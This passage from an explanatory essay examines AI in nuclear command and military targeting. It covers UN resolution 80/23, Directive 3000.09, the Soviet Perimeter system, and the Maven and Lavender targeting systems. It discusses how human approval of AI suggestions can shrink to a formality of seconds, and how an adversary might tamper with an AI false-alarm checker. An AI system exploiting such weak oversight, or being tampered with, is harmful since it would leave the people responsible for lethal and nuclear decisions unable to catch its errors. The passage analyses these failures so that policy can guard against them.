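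The strictest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands "human control and oversight" over all nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The Assembly adopted it 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states. Every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, as Mennesson and Harjani note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). France opposed it at the committee stage, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, even though the resolution cites France's own promise.

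A government can thus promise human control and still reject others' demands for it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States objected to a broader resolution on military AI because it might lead to centralised global control of the technology. At a conference in December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

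### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule for weapons in general is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which binds the whole Pentagon and the armed forces. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum level, so a weapon with a human on the loop, or with nobody able to intervene, can comply. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiments, ran the responsible Pentagon office in 2023. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The directive instead relies on procedure, requiring weapons to pass testing and review. The people who use them must also act with appropriate care and within the law of war and the rules of engagement,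 according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

The directive's text may soon change or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. The aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed revision could shorten testing and limit human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also requires yearly reviews. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its 3 September deadline.

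| Rule | Who is bound | Steps covered | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The US government, until it changes its policy | Informing and executing the president's decision | Nobody outside the government |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Two governments, politically only | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Neither side can check the other |
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 version | The Pentagon and US forces | Design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Pentagon reviewers, with questions from Congress |
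| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nobody, legally | All nuclear command, control and communications | Nobody; states may report voluntarily |

Saltini and Pan see no simple way to verify promises of human control. An inspector can count missile silos, but would need access to a state's most secret software and procedures to learn what a commander sees before deciding. Even then, the state could change the software after the inspector left.

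Checks inside a government are also limited, because a promise of human judgement depends on staff who can tell whether a system allows it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of them said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines are a memo rather than an order.

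### Perimeter

The Soviet Union took a different approach with Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. Most of what is publicly known about how it works comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and designers. The National Security Archive says that only Russian declassification could show how it developed. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed the system's existence in 2011 when he told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that it was still on duty, but he did not confirm the rules by which it operates.

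Nicholas Thompson gave the fullest popular account of those rules in Wired magazine in 2009. A senior official would first have to switch the system on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, the system would test its links to the General Staff. If the links worked and no further signs of attack appeared for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it would shut down, because somebody with authority was presumably still alive. If the links were down, it would pass launch authority to a small crew in a deep bunker. According to the National Security Archive, the crew could then launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

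One of Thompson's sources was Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter. Yarynich argued that the system made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch Perimeter on and wait. If the warning was false, no explosions would follow and there would be no launch. If it was real, retaliation would come even if the leader was dead. In the terms of the risk model by Barrett and colleagues, the leader would no longer face a deadline for resolving the alarm.

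The logic is sound within limits, and it holds even if the adversary doesn't know about the system, because the system reassures the leader who owns it. But no public record shows a Soviet leader choosing to wait because of Perimeter. The Soviet Union also began preparing to fire during an attack in the same decade, so its planners apparently did not treat assured retaliation as a full substitute for that option. Submarines that would survive a first strike offer the same reassurance without delegating launch authority to a crew in a bunker.

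Perimeter also moves the danger to a later point, when the bunker crew decides whether to launch. All of its conditions must be met, which protects against a single faulty sensor, but one event could meet two of them. A nuclear explosion near a command centre, whether from a terrorist bomb, an accident or a limited attack, could also cut that centre's communications. The crew would then make the final decision with little information beyond what the machine gave them, which makes them a weak check. Bruce Blair was reportedly uneasy when he learned how few people held launch orders amid so much automation.

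### Maven and Lavender

AI has so far affected decisions in war mostly by helping staff find and choose conventional targets. The Maven Smart System is Pentagon software that combines satellite images and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps officers assign weapons to them. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 paper by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes how a US Army corps used it. About 20 people could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

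The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven, using Anthropic's Claude model, had suggested hundreds of targets for the war against Iran and ranked them by importance. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour, far below the corps's goal. We can't infer from this rate how long anyone reviewed each target, because planners could have examined many of them weeks earlier. In a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that AI supported intelligence analysis and planning in Iran.

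On 28 February a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) presents it as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. The case for blaming AI is incomplete, because armies hit wrong targets from outdated files long before they used AI. Only the target's history would show whether AI introduced the error, repeated it or played no part. Even so, faster targeting can leave less time for someone to notice that a file is old.

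Six Israeli intelligence officers described an Israeli system called Lavender to the reporter Yuval Abraham, who published their accounts in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They said it rated people in Gaza by their likelihood of belonging to an armed group and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. In a sample check, it was reportedly right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and that staff mainly confirmed the person was a man.

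The Israeli military disputed this, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since a rule may require independent examination while officers under pressure skip it. If the officers were right, the review could catch few of the system's errors. An error rate of 10% across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked, and checking a target's sex would catch only the women among them. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how often they rejected one would show which account is closer to the truth.

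### Whether faster targeting affects escalation

None of this shows that AI caused miscalculated escalation. The evidence from Gaza and Iran concerns who was hit after leaders had decided to fight, and neither Israel nor the United States was using these systems to judge whether a nuclear attack was under way. The cases do show that human approval can be a formality that takes only seconds, which is relevant to any system that requires such approval.

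AI could also lead to escalation more directly, by making an adversary fear losing its weapons. Shanahan worries about AI that could continuously track mobile missile launchers or submarines at sea. A state that expected to lose those weapons would have more reason to use them early, or to give commanders advance authority to launch them. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the success of AI-assisted strikes in Iran could make "left of launch" operations, which use attacks or sabotage to stop missiles before they take off, more tempting. If a government strikes because software predicts a launch, dual phenomenology cannot catch a wrong prediction, since there is no missile for a satellite or radar to detect.

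Prediction software may also reduce escalation. Rhombus Power, an American company, told Politico that its software had helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that suspicious activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use, but this is a seller's account of its own product. The New Republic, which repeats the claim, also reports that about 25,000 of the software's 32,000 predictions in 2023 were accurate, or 78%. That figure is hard to interpret unless we know how difficult the predictions were. Software that predicted "no attack" every day would almost always be right but would never warn of an attack.

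### When AI shapes what the leader sees

Shanahan thinks the debate has focused too much on the launch decision, which is the easiest step to reserve for people. A leader depends on assessments that pass through sensors, intelligence reports and planning staff, and AI may enter at any of these points. An analyst could use a language model to summarise reports for a conventional operation, and a nuclear planner could later rely on the summary without knowing where it came from. The leader would still make the decision, as the Biden–Xi statement requires, but might base it on an error that nobody in the room could trace.

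During the false alarms of June 1980, officers became suspicious partly because the command posts' screens showed different numbers. A system that merged all the feeds into one shared picture would have shown everyone the same false count and removed that clue. People also often follow a machine's advice when it is presented confidently. Even the West Point cadets, who did better than the public, followed wrong advice about one time in twelve. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat quoted in Inter Press Service's *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (2026), says that fast processing could leave leaders less time to deliberate and calm a crisis.

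McGuire would reserve only the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans. He calls the slogan "no AI" in nuclear command profoundly wrong because he expects AI to greatly improve early warning. The disagreement over AI in nuclear command is partly about what counts as AI. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The Federation of American Scientists' participants said AI was already there, mainly in early warning and signal processing, but they were counting older, rule-based software. A rule that restricts "AI" without defining it could therefore forbid programs that have run for decades, or fail to cover a new one.

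CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing a similar gap in Directive 3000.09 by counting software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The rules would then cover systems like Maven as well as the drone or missile that carries out the strike.

Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to map how AI in ordinary military systems could affect nuclear decisions. Disclosure takes little effort, but analysts can disclose only what they know, and much of AI's influence may come through reports they receive from others. The Federation of American Scientists recommends barring AI from the most sensitive parts of the nuclear command system, such as launch authority, and training staff so that they keep their own skills. It also wants planners to compare AI with simpler measures before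 adopting it. A change in doctrine that removed the need to launch within minutes might give a president more time than any software could. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* called for cooperative agreements that turn the general principle of human control into operational safeguards.

Saltini and Pan would replace the emphasis on human control with a numerical limit on risk, like those regulators have set for nuclear power plants. Analysts would draw an event tree that starts, for example, with an AI reporting a missile that does not exist. They would estimate the chance that backup systems miss the error, then the chance that operators do, and add up the results for all such starting points. If the total exceeded an agreed limit, the state would have to change the system. Saltini and Pan suggest, for example, a limit of one accidental launch in 10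 million years.

This has the advantage of judging the whole chain, including people who approve whatever they see. But the median estimate in Barrett and colleagues' model, 0.9% a year, is 90,000 times higher than the suggested limit. Confirming from experience that a system met the limit, at the usual 95% confidence level, would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch. The estimate would depend on guesses about how people behave in a crisis, which Saltini and Pan admit the method handles poorly. They reply that if nobody can calculate the risk with confidence, it is better to find that out than to trust in a human in the loop. Their more modest goal, that AI should not increase the risk, is easier to test, because researchers could run the same recorded alarms through a warning system with and without AI and compare the errors.

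### AI as a check on false alarms

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposed an algorithm that would look for evidence that an alarm is false and present that case to leaders while everyone else fears an attack. This is the role that popular accounts give Petrov. Sankaran argues that warning systems already process data quickly, so more speed would add little, and that by the time an alarm reaches leaders, they may have little to do except endorse what the sensors report. He would train the algorithm on records of past false alarms.

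Several tools of this kind are in development. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was working on software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other systems could compare an infrared signal with those of known missiles, or recognise a failing sensor from unusual readings.

Such tools would probably have helped with some of the historical alarms more than others. Software that could recognize a failing sensor or misleading sunlight might have identified the 1983 alarm at Serpukhov-15 as false, and better tracking might have identified the falling rocket body of October 1979. The infrared comparison would have had nothing to examine in June 1980, because no sensor had detected anything, but a program that compared NORAD's messages with the raw sensor data could have found the fault at once.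 Such tools would have helped least with the Soviet submarine missiles of March 1980 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995, because those were real launches and the question was where they were going and why. In the Norwegian case, a copy of Norway's notice would have been more useful than better software.

Speed may help more than Sankaran allows if it shortens the time needed to resolve an alarm. In Barrett and colleagues' model, about 40% of alarms that suggest an attack on the United States from a nearby submarine are still unresolved at the deadline. If AI halved the average time needed to resolve one, the share would fall to 18%. The gain would disappear if leaders responded by shortening the deadline.

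Training a program to assess missile warnings is a harder problem. The United States held thousands of routine conferences over harmless events in 1979 and 1980 alone, and test launches provide sensor data on real missiles. But serious false alarms have been few and have had very different causes, and there has never been a nuclear missile attack to learn from. A program could therefore become good at recognising familiar faults and still be unreliable on a new one.

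An algorithm built to generate arguments that an alarm is false may also generate convincing ones when the attack is real. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader thinks there is a 50% chance of a real attack, and that the algorithm generates a convincing argument in 90% of false alarms. If it also does so in 10% of real attacks, its argument should lower the leader's estimate to 10%. If it does so in 60% of real attacks, the estimate should fall only to 40%. Testers would need to measure both rates. An adversary planning an attack would also have a strong reason to tamper with the program.

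Giving such a program a veto would add another check in series and raise the risk of missing a real attack, which is the tradeoff in the always/never dilemma. The program would be safer as an adviser, particularly if duty officers saw its reasons in the first minutes, when they could still telephone a radar site to test them. It would also need its own connection to the raw sensor data, because a program that read only the merged picture would inherit the faults it was supposed to find.
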